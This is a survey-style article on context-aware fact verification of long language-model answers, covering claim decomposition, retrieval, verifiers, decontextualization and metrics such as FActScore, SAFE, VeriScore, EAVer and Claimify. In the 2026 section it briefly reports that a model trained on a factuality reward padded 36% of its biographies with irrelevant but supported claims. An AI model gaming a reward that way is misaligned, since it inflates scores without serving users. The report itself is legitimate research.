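# Context-Aware Fact Verification: Checking a Claim Together with Its Source Sentence and Surrounding Text

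## How long texts are fact-checked one claim at a time

Context-aware fact verification is automatic fact-checking in which the program that judges a statement also receives the text the statement came from. Most work on it concerns long answers by large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which often mix correct and invented details in the same paragraph. Fact-checking programs usually split such an answer into short statements and look each one up separately. But a statement taken out of its sentence can lose the name, date or condition that made it true or false.

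The standard procedure, usually called decompose-then-verify, has four steps. First, decomposition splits the text into claims, short statements that a program can check one by one. A claim that carries a single piece of information is called an atomic claim. Second, a retrieval step looks for evidence on each claim, in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web. Third, a verifier, now usually a language model, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Finally, the program calculates the share of claims that are supported. If a biography yields 20 claims and the evidence supports 14 of them, the biography scores 70%. According to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), most work on the factuality of long texts still measures precision this way.

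A single verdict on a whole paragraph would give readers very little information, though it would take far less work. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Under an all-or-nothing rule, nearly every long answer fails. In their example, two biographies both score zero under this rule, although one has 66.7% of its claims supported and the other has 10%. Adding a "partly supported" label does not solve the problem, because annotators tend to disagree about what counts as partial.

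Separate verdicts on each claim also show where the errors are. Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT Wikipedia passages and had it correct biographies it had written. When they added human verdicts on the individual claims, the overlap between its corrections and those of human editors rose from 16.8 to 28.3 on a 100-point scale.

### FActScore: one person, one article

The same paper gave the procedure its best-known form. For a response $y$ with a list of atomic claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

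$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, so refusals drop out. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, which is why Min and colleagues chose them. The score measures precision only: a model that writes three safe sentences can beat one that writes a full and mostly correct life.

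Freelance fact-checkers first checked the claims by hand in biographies of 183 people. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI 71.5%. At about $4 per biography, checking by hand was too expensive to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues automated it.

The automatic version splits the response into sentences and gives them to InstructGPT one at a time, along with examples of sentences split into claims. Because the model is given none of the surrounding sentences, pronouns remain in the claims. One of the examples turns a sentence about a musician into claims such as "He is successful" and "He is a producer". The program then retrieves five passages for each claim, all from the Wikipedia article about the biography's subject. The search query combines the claim with that person's name, as Lage and Ostermann (2025) explain in *OpenFActScore*,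 a rebuild of the system with open models.

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) reprints the verifier's prompt, which opens with an instruction to answer a question about a named topic. The evidence passages come next, followed by the claim and the words "True or False?". The prompt does not include the source sentence, which is the sentence in the checked text that the claim came from.

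The human annotators saw the source sentence, and their instructions told them to use it. In one example from the instructions, the sentence says that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at Sorbonne University. The claim "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" then counts as supported only if she was there when she won. An automatic verifier that doesn't see the source sentence cannot apply this rule. The best variants of the automatic score still came within two percentage points of the human score, but this compares only totals, in which false "supported" verdicts can cancel out false "unsupported" ones. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the other verifier they tested, yet often gave a less accurate total because its errors were mostly in the same direction and so did not cancel out.

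The totals also depend heavily on which models split the text and judge the claims. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% under two versions of the original program, and 50.1% under Lage and Ostermann's rebuild. Across ten models, the rebuild's scores correlate with the original ones at over 0.99, so FActScore is much more trustworthy for comparing models than for measuring how much of a text is true.

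### SAFE: the open web

FActScore checks claims against an article that must be chosen in advance, but for most questions people ask a chatbot, no single article is enough to check the answer. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Its system, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), adds two steps between splitting the text into claims and searching for evidence.

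SAFE begins much as FActScore does, with a model that splits each sentence into claims without seeing the neighbouring sentences. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which presents a later metric of the same family, notes that SAFE reuses FActScore's splitting prompt and adds only a short task description in front.

Next, a language model revises each claim, using the response it came from to replace vague references with what they stand for, so that "the album" becomes the album's title. This step adds information from the surrounding text to the claim. The model then considers the claim alongside the user's question and the response, and decides whether it is relevant enough to be worth checking. Wei and colleagues illustrate the need for this step with an answer about the Eiffel Tower that also mentions that the Nile is in Egypt.

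For each remaining claim, the model writes a Google query and reads the results, repeating this up to five times. It then rates the claim, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes as judging whether the retrieved results support or refute it. When rating, the model has only the revised claim and those results, not the source sentence, the rest of the response or the user's question. It therefore lacks any context that the revision step left out of the claim, and it cannot detect a wrong name inserted during revision.

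SAFE also changed the arithmetic, to stop short answers from winning by caution. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, precision is $P=S/T$. Recall is $R_K=\min(1,S/K)$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

An answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 has a precision of 0.75. If $K$ is 60, its recall is 0.5 and its score is 0.6. A high $K$ makes the formula favour long answers even where a short one would be enough.

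Checking one relevant claim this way can take up to 13 calls, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026): one to revise the claim, one to judge its relevance, five to write queries, five to run them, and one to reach a verdict. An answer with 40 such claims could need 520 calls.

Song and colleagues questioned SAFE's relevance check. They ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the check discarded 11% of the 211 claims, although more than half of those discarded were relevant. When the question was about beautifully decorated castles, for instance, it discarded the construction dates of a castle that the answer gave as an example. Five texts are a small sample, and Song and colleagues were presenting a competing method. Their stronger objection is that Wei and colleagues tested SAFE's accuracy only on FActScore's biographies, the kind of text for which its extra steps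 matter least.

### Why a missing name matters more on the open web

In a FActScore run, the claim "He is a producer" doesn't identify who "he" is, but this is mostly harmless. Every passage comes from one person's article and the prompt repeats that person's name, so the verifier will match "he" to the right man. Song and colleagues conclude that unresolved references are not a problem for FActScore.

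A claim taken out of context can be misjudged even when the checker has the correct article. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts reached with the correct article and attributed 7% to claims that depended on their context. A pronoun in a biography may refer to the subject's father or director, and knowing the article does not restore a date left out of the claim. Wanner and colleagues later found that FActScore's average over 12 models rose from 33.0% to 46.0% when they rewrote the claims to stand alone. The higher score is not necessarily more accurate, but the wording of the claims plainly affected the verdicts.

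The safeguards disappear on the open web, because the program has to use the claim itself to find the right page. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "The album was released in 2018", which as a search query fits any album of that year. The program may find nothing useful and mark a true claim as unsupported. Worse, it may find a page about another album and mark a false claim as supported.

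A claim can look complete once its pronouns are replaced and still be ambiguous, because several people can share a full name. Gunjal and Durrett tested SAFE's revision prompt on 726 claims about people with namesakes, such as Dick Hanley the swimmer and Dick Hanley the footballer. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on the right person's page. By this measure, 68.7% of verdicts were correct without revision and 73.4% with it. The prompt changed 72.6% of the claims, but when Gunjal and Durrett read 25 of the changed claims, they judged 76% still ambiguous. The prompt should have less trouble with ordinary text, since this test set consists entirely of claims about people with namesakes.

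### Context and evidence, factuality and faithfulness

A fact-checker uses context to work out what a claim means, then uses evidence from outside the checked text to decide whether the claim is true. Context is the source sentence, the text around it and the user's question. In the album example, the title is context because it comes from the checked text, and the page that gives the release date is evidence.

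Gunjal and Durrett express the same distinction in symbols. A claim $c$ from a response $r$ to a prompt $x$ has the meaning $I(c\mid x,r)$, which is checked against a separate set of documents. One of their examples is the claim "All taxes must be paid by April 15". The context shows that the passage is about the United States, and a page on tax deadlines can then confirm or refute the date. The passage can't count as evidence for the date because it is the text being checked.

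Published prompts sometimes call the evidence "context". FActScore prompts the verifier to judge "based on the given context", where "context" means the Wikipedia passages used as evidence.

Factuality is agreement with the world, whereas faithfulness is agreement with a document given in advance, such as the article being summarized. A summary that repeats a mistake in the article is faithful but false. A summary that corrects the mistake without saying so is unfaithful, even though it is true. Lage and Ostermann draw a related distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which add material that is not in the prompt and may well be true.

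FActScore falls between the two standards. It is meant to measure factuality, but it checks claims against one chosen source, so Lage and Ostermann treat that source as a document the text must abide by. For biographies, the difference between being supported by that source and being factual is modest. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the rest of the web, and found support for three. SAFE comes closer to measuring factuality because it is not tied to one source, but it has to find the right page.

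### How such pipelines look in 2026

Newer systems still follow the basic procedure but have begun to merge its steps. *ElementCheck* lists two of them, VeriFastScore and FaStFact. VeriFastScore uses one trained model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass over evidence gathered beforehand. FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when its confidence is already high.

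Splitting text into claims has also become fairly reliable, at least in some settings. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 decompositions. Eleven had defects, including five that shifted the meaning slightly and only two that left a reference unresolved. Correcting all eleven changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across the 120. This is reassuring about pronouns, but shifts in meaning were more common and are harder to spot.

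Developers now also use these scores as training rewards, so problems the scores don't detect do more harm. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five methods for training models to be more factual. One method rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, whether or not it answered the question, and 36% of the resulting model's biographies contained irrelevant claims. Filtering out such claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. Song and colleagues had seen nothing like the stray remark about the Nile in their own experiments. SAFE's relevance check seems to have been a poor solution to a problem that became serious once training rewarded models for padding their answers.

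In EAVer, which departs further from the older designs, a single model reads the question and the whole response, lists the claims, and labels each with a confidence level and the person or thing it concerns. Claims about the same person or thing form a group. If the model is highly confident of every claim in a group, it judges them all without searching. Otherwise, it runs one search for the group, writes a short memo of what it found, and uses the memo to judge all the claims. Everything stays in one transcript, so the question and the full response are still available when the model judges a claim.

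Zheng and colleagues trained several small models to do this using 1,447 worked demonstrations. The version built on Qwen3-8B, an open model, needed 3.1 searches per response, compared with 35.9 for FActScore and 106.9 for SAFE. On FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labelled claims not used in training, it scored 74.1 on a measure that gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, compared with 64.6 for FActScore and 62.1 for SAFE. EAVer still accepted 35.9% of the unsupported claims as true, compared with 65.6% for SAFE. These figures cover only the claims that a string comparison could match to the human list, which may disadvantage systems that word their claims differently.

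It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping the context in the transcript, because Zheng and colleagues did not test a version that judged each claim without the question and the response. Removing the grouping of claims lowered EAVer's score from 74.1 to 71.8 on that benchmark and raised its searches from 4.1 to 6.4 per response, but the question and the response were still in the transcript during that test.

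## What a claim means in its source text

Whether the words of a claim are true depends on their context. "He was 25 years old" is true of some men at some times, and only the surrounding text shows which man and which time are meant. A fact-checker therefore has to check what a sentence means in its source text, which may differ from what it means when read alone.

A claim extracted from a sentence can mean something different from what the sentence meant in its source text. In an invented example, a chatbot writes, "Anna and Clara Weiss founded the instrument maker Weiss in 1998. She left in 2004, when it had 40 employees." According to the evidence, also invented, Clara left in 2004, when the firm had 40 employees, and it has 300 now. A program that splits the second sentence into claims might produce "Weiss has 40 employees". The evidence contradicts this claim, so the program counts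 an error even though the chatbot gave the correct figure for 2004.

The first half of that sentence has a different problem, because "She" could be Anna or Clara and the answer doesn't make clear which. The evidence mentions only Clara's departure. A checker who therefore reads "She" as Clara and marks the claim as supported is using the evidence to decide what the claim means, and gives the answer credit for identifying Clara when it didn't.

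### The attribution test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formally defines what a checker should judge. A machine-written sentence is attributable if an identified document supports it. Attribution is therefore a standard of faithfulness to the document, whether or not the document is correct.

A standalone proposition is a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time of writing, $t$, is known. One example is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." "He was 25 years old" is not standalone because it doesn't identify the person or the occasion. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not standalone, because the occasion is still missing. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is standalone because the reader needs only the time of writing to interpret it.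 Harrison died in November 2001, so the sentence was false in 2010 and true in 2021.

A standalone proposition $s$ is attributable to a document $P$ if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the statement "According to $P$, $s$". The sentence about Harrison's age is attributable to a paragraph that gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968), although the hearer has to calculate his age from them.

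Most sentences in a conversation or an essay depend on their context for meaning. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about Harrison's first solo album, learns its title, and asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies "he was 25 years old". To test such a reply, they use its explicature, a linguistics term for the full proposition that a sentence expresses in its context. Here, the explicature is that Harrison was 25 years old when "Wonderwall Music" came out.

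Formally, the context is a pair $c=(c_l,t)$, where $c_l$ is the preceding text. The explicature $E(c,s)$ is a paraphrase of $s$ that a reader can interpret without $c_l$, and that is true under exactly the same conditions as $s$ was in $c$. If the meaning of $s$ stays unclear even in context, then $E(c,s)=\text{NULL}$. The reply "the band was The Beatles" would get this value, because nobody in the conversation had mentioned a band. A sentence $s$ in context $c$ is attributable to $P$ when four conditions hold:

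1. The system supplied $P$ along with $s$.
2. The sentence is interpretable in context, so $E(c,s)\neq\text{NULL}$.
3. $E(c,s)$ is a standalone proposition, which rules out questions, for example.
4. A generic hearer would affirm "According to $P$, $E(c,s)$", interpreted at time $t$.

Rashkin and colleagues had human annotators work through this in two stages. They first judged whether they understood the output, and saw the document only if they did. Hiding the document was crucial for strict judgments, because people who can see it may use it to fill gaps in the output, as with "She" in the Weiss example.

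Even with this precaution, people often disagree about whether a text is clear. On a sample of 50 news summaries, individual annotators agreed with two expert judges 60% of the time on whether a summary was interpretable, and 86% of the time on whether the article supported it. The summaries came from article highlights, whose clipped style often leaves references vague. On conversational answers, agreement was 81% for interpretability and 78% for support.

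Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, define a good rewrite of a sentence in nearly the same terms. It must be interpretable with no preceding text and keep the original's truth-conditional meaning (the conditions under which it is true). They deliberately leave out implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and the reply is "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The explicature fills in the team and the tournament. The reply also conveys that Croatia has never won, but the rewrite does not have to preserve this because it is an implicature.

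### Six ways a claim depends on its context

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity that matter when a program splits up a text. Referential ambiguity means it is unclear what a word or phrase refers to. In their example, "They will update the policy next year", the ambiguous phrases are "They", "the policy" and "next year". Structural ambiguity means the grammar allows more than one reading.

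Pronouns are the simplest example of words that depend on context for their reference. In *WildClaims* (2025), a study of factual claims in chatbot conversations, "It was released in 2010" means little unless the reader knows from the conversation that "It" is the first iPad. Phrases such as "the copper statue" also need context to identify what they refer to.

Shared names can cause confusion, as with the two Dick Hanleys. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search for that claim could find a building architect called John Miller. The evidence can also leave a name incomplete. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the system's answer named Ann Veneman as the winner of an award, but the document had only "she" and "veneman". Three of the five annotators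 refused to count the answer as supported, and more context from the answer could not have helped them because the full name was missing from the document.

The plain present tense is relative to the time of writing, just as "last year" and "so far" are. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* that whether "Alice is the CEO of Company X" is true depends on the date. Their Japanese benchmark has 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to 85 questions, 46% of which have answers that can change over time. Each label holds for a stated date. When they gave the verifier that date, scores changed significantly for only three of the six models, so putting a date in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Rewriting the claim may not supply the date either. Choi and colleagues leave "thus far" in their rewritten sentences because they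 assume the time of writing is still known.

A claim taken out of its source text often loses conditions and limits of scope but still looks complete. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. If the claim is extracted as "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find him opposing regulation of AI or health care, and the verifier may then reject the claim even though its source sentence was correct. Choi and colleagues analysed 200 Wikipedia sentences and found that 7% needed an added phrase to limit the whole sentence, such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" after a statement that a film won the Palme d'Or.

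Attributing a statement to a speaker can change what a claim is about. "According to CNN, solar power could dominate the US grid" is true if CNN reported it, even if solar power never dominates the grid. Without the first three words, the claim becomes a forecast about electricity. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a verifier with a rule for such claims. If a claim contains wording such as "said" or "according to", and the first verdict is "supported" or "refuted", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time. If they do not, the program can change the verdict to "not enough information". The rule is not triggered if the extractor has already removed the reporting words.

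When a sentence is structurally ambiguous, a program that splits it into claims has to choose one reading. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies did both things, or that A worked on energy and B on agriculture. The claim "AI has advanced sustainable agriculture at Company A" follows only from the first reading.

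### Ambiguity that context settles, and ambiguity it cannot

Metropolitansky and Larson hold that context settles an ambiguity when a group of readers would probably agree on the reading. A sentence might mention energy and agriculture alongside Companies A and B without making clear which goes with which. If the surrounding text says that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers will match energy to A and agriculture to B. If it only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", they can't tell. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, drops any sentence whose ambiguity the context doesn't settle.

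Other systems make the same distinction. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts the model to resolve references using only the question and context, and to stop and return "Cannot be decontextualized" if several reasonable meanings remain. *TriQua* (2026) uses the distinction to grade extractors. A claim fails if it contains a pronoun or other pointer that the source text resolves, but passes if the source text is equally vague, which the grading prompt calls "inherited ambiguity". "She left in 2004" would therefore pass if the source text doesn't identify "she". This avoids penalizing the extractor for the source's vagueness, but a verifier still has no definite statement to check.

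The claims that a program might extract from the second Weiss sentence show both kinds of ambiguity:

| Claim | Does it match the answer? | Verdict on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss has 40 employees | No, the answer gives the figure for 2004 | Refuted |
| Weiss had 40 employees | Yes, but without the year | Depends on the year the verifier assumes |
| The instrument maker Weiss had 40 employees in 2004 | Yes | Supported |
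| She left in 2004 | Yes, but "She" could be either founder | None possible |
| Clara Weiss left in 2004 | No, the name is a guess | Supported |
| Anna Weiss left in 2004 | No, the name is a guess | Not supported |

Under the attribution definition, the second sentence as a whole has no explicature because part of it is unclear. Splitting the sentence produces a separate claim about the staff figure, which does have an explicature because it means the same thing whichever founder left. So although decomposition can create ambiguity, it can also confine an existing ambiguity to one claim.

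Some claims remain ambiguous even when a checker reads the whole text. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of fact-checking in medicine, found that annotators kept disagreeing about what patients' social media posts meant, even after receiving structured descriptions to narrow the possible readings. One patient wrote that pineapple juice is "good for sinus issues". Only the patient could say which condition the juice is supposed to help and by how much.

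### Does the verifier need the context?

A verdict should apply to what a claim means in its source text, but extracting the claim can change its meaning. The verifier therefore needs either the original context or a claim reworded to restore the original meaning.

Professional fact-checkers accept the first premise. The published principles of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, require close attention to a claim's exact wording, the comments around it and the question that prompted it. They also cover the point the speaker was trying to make, which goes beyond the explicature. That last part is hard to apply to a language model, and Rashkin and colleagues avoid the difficulty by relying on what a generic hearer would affirm. Stopping at the explicature makes the test more manageable, but it misses texts that mislead through true statements, for instance by merging two people into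 one.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the second premise by having a model judge whether extracted claims followed from the source sentence, its context and the question. With SAFE's extraction steps, 96.6% of claims did. The lowest figure, 89.1%, was for a method by Wanner and colleagues that splits and rewrites in one step, and the highest was 99.2%. These figures are rough, because the model disagreed with Metropolitansky and Larson's own labels on 5 of 80 claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports a crude distortion, in which a method based on grammatical structure produced the claim "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".

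Such figures also miss claims that are incomplete but not distorted. "Weiss had 40 employees" follows from the source sentence, so it would count as a success, but a verifier that finds a page giving the number as 300 may still reject it. However, extraction errors may have little effect on a total score, as the manual review for *VetScore* found. The second premise holds for only a minority of claims.

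An obvious objection to this conclusion is that a good extractor would write claims that need no further context, and for many sentences this is right. For example, "The instrument maker Weiss had 40 employees in 2004" is clear on its own. Some incomplete claims are harmless too. Metropolitansky and Larson mention a claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount and so helped George W. Bush become president, which can only be the US Supreme Court.

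However, the extractor must read the context to write such claims, so the reply moves the use of context to an earlier step. It also assumes that every sentence can be rewritten to stand alone. Choi and colleagues' annotators judged that roughly 10% of Wikipedia sentences could not, often because they belonged to a longer story. The annotators sometimes disagreed. For a sentence on the death of Castor, two thought it was enough to add "In Greek mythology", while others considered the sentence impossible to rewrite. They could make only minor edits, so freer rewriting might save some of these sentences. But news and fiction proved harder than Wikipedia in a pilot study, which is partly why Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia.

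Repair also adds material that may be wrong. Wanner and colleagues describe how it can turn "He was a director" into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". The verifier then has to judge the decade as well as the profession, and it may reject the repaired claim because the decade is wrong, even though the original claim was correct.

*The Warrant Gap* (2026) offers an alternative to repairing the claim or adding context. It leaves the extracted parts as they are and rescores the retrieved evidence against the full claim. This method still depends on the original wording, but uses it to select evidence rather than to rewrite the parts.

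Supplying the context is also risky, because a verifier may treat it as evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave six models the passage that settled each claim, then added the user's question and the full answer. Macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels, fell from 0.67–0.75 to 0.33–0.37 for the four small open models and from 0.78 to 0.71 for GPT-5.1, and barely changed for Claude Sonnet 5. One open model increased the share of claims it labelled "supported" from 54% to 93%, although it was instructed to use the added text only to resolve references. The benchmark's claims had already been rewritten to restore names, times and conditions, so the added text had little left to clarify. The experiment therefore measures the harm from added context much better than the help it could give with a claim like "Weiss has 40 employees".

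## Rewriting claims so that they can be read alone

In decontextualization, a program reads the surrounding text once, writes whatever the claim needs into the claim itself, and passes only the rewritten claim to the verifier. The verifier therefore cannot mistake the surrounding text for evidence, as some small models apparently did in Niwa and colleagues' experiment. *Get the gist?* (2023), which studies the technique with language models, traces the term to a 2020 paper and credits Choi and colleagues with generalizing it. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) applies the same principle to citation checking by reformulating a claim before comparing it with the cited work.

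### Four kinds of edit

Choi and colleagues showed annotators a sentence within its Wikipedia article and asked them to make it stand alone with small changes, mostly by copying phrases from the article or deleting words. The edits fall into four groups:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace or complete a reference | Meg | Megan "Meg" Griffin |
| Remove a linking phrase | For instance, Alaska could be regarded as the highest state | Alaska could be regarded as the highest state |
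| Add a phrase that limits a noun or the whole sentence | all fights | all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship |
| Add background | Charles Darwin | Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist |

The first and third kinds restore the names and conditions that a verifier needs. The fourth, which is optional, appeared in 10% of a sample of 200 sentences. It makes a sentence easier for people to read but gives a verifier one more detail to check.

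About 60% of the sentences needed edits and could be fixed, and about 30% already stood alone. When annotators edited the same sentence, only about a third of their individual edits matched another annotator's. Yet Choi and colleagues reviewed 100 of the rewrites and judged 89% correct in content, which suggests that a sentence can have several good rewrites.

They also trained a model with 11 billion parameters to rewrite sentences using the article's title, the section headings and the paragraph. Two of the researchers compared rewrites of 100 sentences and judged 67.5% of the model's correct and complete, against 78.5% of the human ones. The model's main fault was adding too little. It supplied only 31% of the words that people added, though most of the words it did add matched human additions. It rarely invented facts. Prompted language models can add too much, as the later systems show.

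### VeriScore: rewriting during extraction

Song and colleagues' VeriScore metric has no separate rewriting step. Its extractor reads a sliding window containing the sentence to be split, up to three sentences before it and at most one after it. If the text answers a question, the extractor reads the question first. Otherwise, it starts with the paragraph's opening sentence if the paragraph has more than five sentences. Markers show the model which sentence to take claims from, and the rest of the window helps it resolve references.

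VeriScore also makes its claims longer. Each should describe a single event or state "with all necessary modifiers", such as the time and place, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." stays a single claim. In the Weiss example, the rule should produce "The instrument maker Weiss had 40 employees in 2004", which keeps the year that a shorter claim would lose. Song and colleagues argue that some statements cannot be split without losing their point, such as the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

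Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with those from SAFE's extraction and revision steps, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. However, they were told to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. The result is therefore good evidence that VeriScore leaves out opinions and trivia, but weak evidence that its claims can be understood alone.

Larger claims are also harder to confirm, because the evidence has to support every part. When annotators judged 320 VeriScore claims against up to ten search results each, they found 55% supported and 3% contradicted. The other 42% were inconclusive, nearly always because the results neither confirmed nor refuted some part of the claim. A few were still too vague despite their modifiers. One claim, that a systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine appeared in a named journal in 2019, did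 not identify the review.

A fixed window can also be too short. In a pilot for Choi and colleagues' study, annotators reported that 10–20% of examples required the full article. Long lists in chatbot answers cause a similar problem. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources", which may be advice or a report of what a company has done. The line that introduces the list would show which is meant, but it may be outside the window.

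### Molecular Facts: adding just enough

A longer window does not help when the text gives a full name that several people share. Gunjal and Durrett discuss the claim "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", about Ann Jansson. Replacing "She" with the name isn't enough, because the evidence may concern another Ann Jansson. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is clearer. Adding her date of birth and her club would identify her more reliably, but a page that confirms the medal but omits those details would no longer support the whole claim.

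They call a claim with the right amount of added information a molecular fact, and define it by two criteria. The first, decontextuality, is Choi and colleagues' requirement that the claim, read alone, must mean what it meant in its source text. The second, minimality, decides between rewrites that meet the first. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of such rewrites and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support the rewrite $m$, the best choice is

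$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}|\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

"Jason Martin, the rugby player" is therefore better than "Jason Martin, the former North Queensland Cowboys player", because more pages about him will mention the sport than the club. A program cannot count every document that might support a claim, so in practice the formula is a guide for writing prompts.

Gunjal and Durrett's method uses two prompts to GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the model identifies the claim's main subject and uses what it learned in training to determine whether other people or things share that name. If they do, it picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession, year of birth or location. A claim about "Charles Osgood" needs such a detail, unlike one about "Julius Robert Oppenheimer". The second prompt gives the model the full response that the claim came from and has it rewrite the claim to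 include a detail of that type. The method assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous.

They compared it with SAFE's revision prompt and a simpler prompt that rewrites in one step, using the 726 claims about people with namesakes. As before, a verdict counted as correct only if it was based on the right person's page. The last two columns come from a manual reading of 25 claims per method.

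| Method | Average words per claim | Correct, all claims | Correct, supported claims | Correct, unsupported claims | Still ambiguous | More added than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | – | – |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 76% | 0% |
| One-step prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 28% | 56% |
| Two-step prompt | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 24% | 24% |

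All three kinds of rewriting helped. The one-step prompt was 1.5 percentage points more accurate overall than the two-step method, even though it often added too much to the claims. The two-step method did better on unsupported claims, but still got about six in ten of them wrong.

Rewriting also changed the kinds of errors. Without it, 16.2% of the claims were true but matched several people's pages. The two-step method cut this to 9.2% because the added details kept some claims from matching the wrong person. But those details also kept some claims from matching any page, so the share that were true but had no support on any page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%.

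### Claimify: refusing to guess

Metropolitansky and Larson criticize Molecular Facts for drawing on the model's memory, which can introduce errors, and for making the model resolve every ambiguity it finds. Their method, Claimify, uses only the question and the surrounding text. It has three stages, each with its own prompt and an adjustable window of context.

Claimify's first stage, selection, checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and removes any parts that aren't. The next stage, disambiguation, checks for referential and structural ambiguity, including commentary by the writer that could be mistaken for something a speaker said. For example, a sentence might say that John spoke of how executives had supported him, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". This could mean that John spoke about mentorship or that the writer drew this lesson. If the context doesn't show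 which is meant, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it. Claimify expands a partial name or an acronym only if the question or the text gives the full form.

The final stage, decomposition, splits the clarified sentence into claims and puts inferred material in brackets. Suppose the question asks about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer says "John has called for peace". Claimify may return "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Metropolitansky and Larson regard such inferences as less reliable than the sentence's own words. The brackets also help trace errors, because a mistake inside them may come from the extractor rather than the answer.

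Claimify can discard useful material because it drops the whole sentence when it cannot resolve an ambiguity. It would drop the second Weiss sentence because "She" could be either founder, and the staff figure would be lost too, although a verifier could have checked it. Dropped sentences also do not count in a score based on the share of supported claims, so a chatbot can be vague about who did what without lowering its score.

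In a test on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, the text entailed about 99% of the claims extracted by each of Claimify and VeriScore. But Claimify's claims covered 87.6% of the verifiable pieces of information in the sentences tested, while VeriScore's covered only 56.1%.

### What a rewrite costs

A claim that stands alone usually carries several pieces of information, so it is no longer atomic. If one piece is wrong, the whole claim fails, and the verdict doesn't show which piece was wrong. Gunjal and Durrett measured this risk on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. When a rewritten claim contained more than one piece of information, a model wrote an article meant to support everything in the answer except one extra detail. In their example, "The album was released in 2018" had become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". An article that gave the date but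 did not call the album a compilation would support the first version and not the second.

After reading the cases where the verdict changed in this way, the researchers concluded that 1.7% of claims rewritten with SAFE's prompt contained a needless and harmful addition, as did 9.6% of those rewritten with the one-step prompt. At the higher rate, a biography with 30 claims would have about three such additions. Because the articles were artificial, the figures show how often such an error could occur. Real evidence might omit the extra detail less often. The experiment did not include the two-step method.

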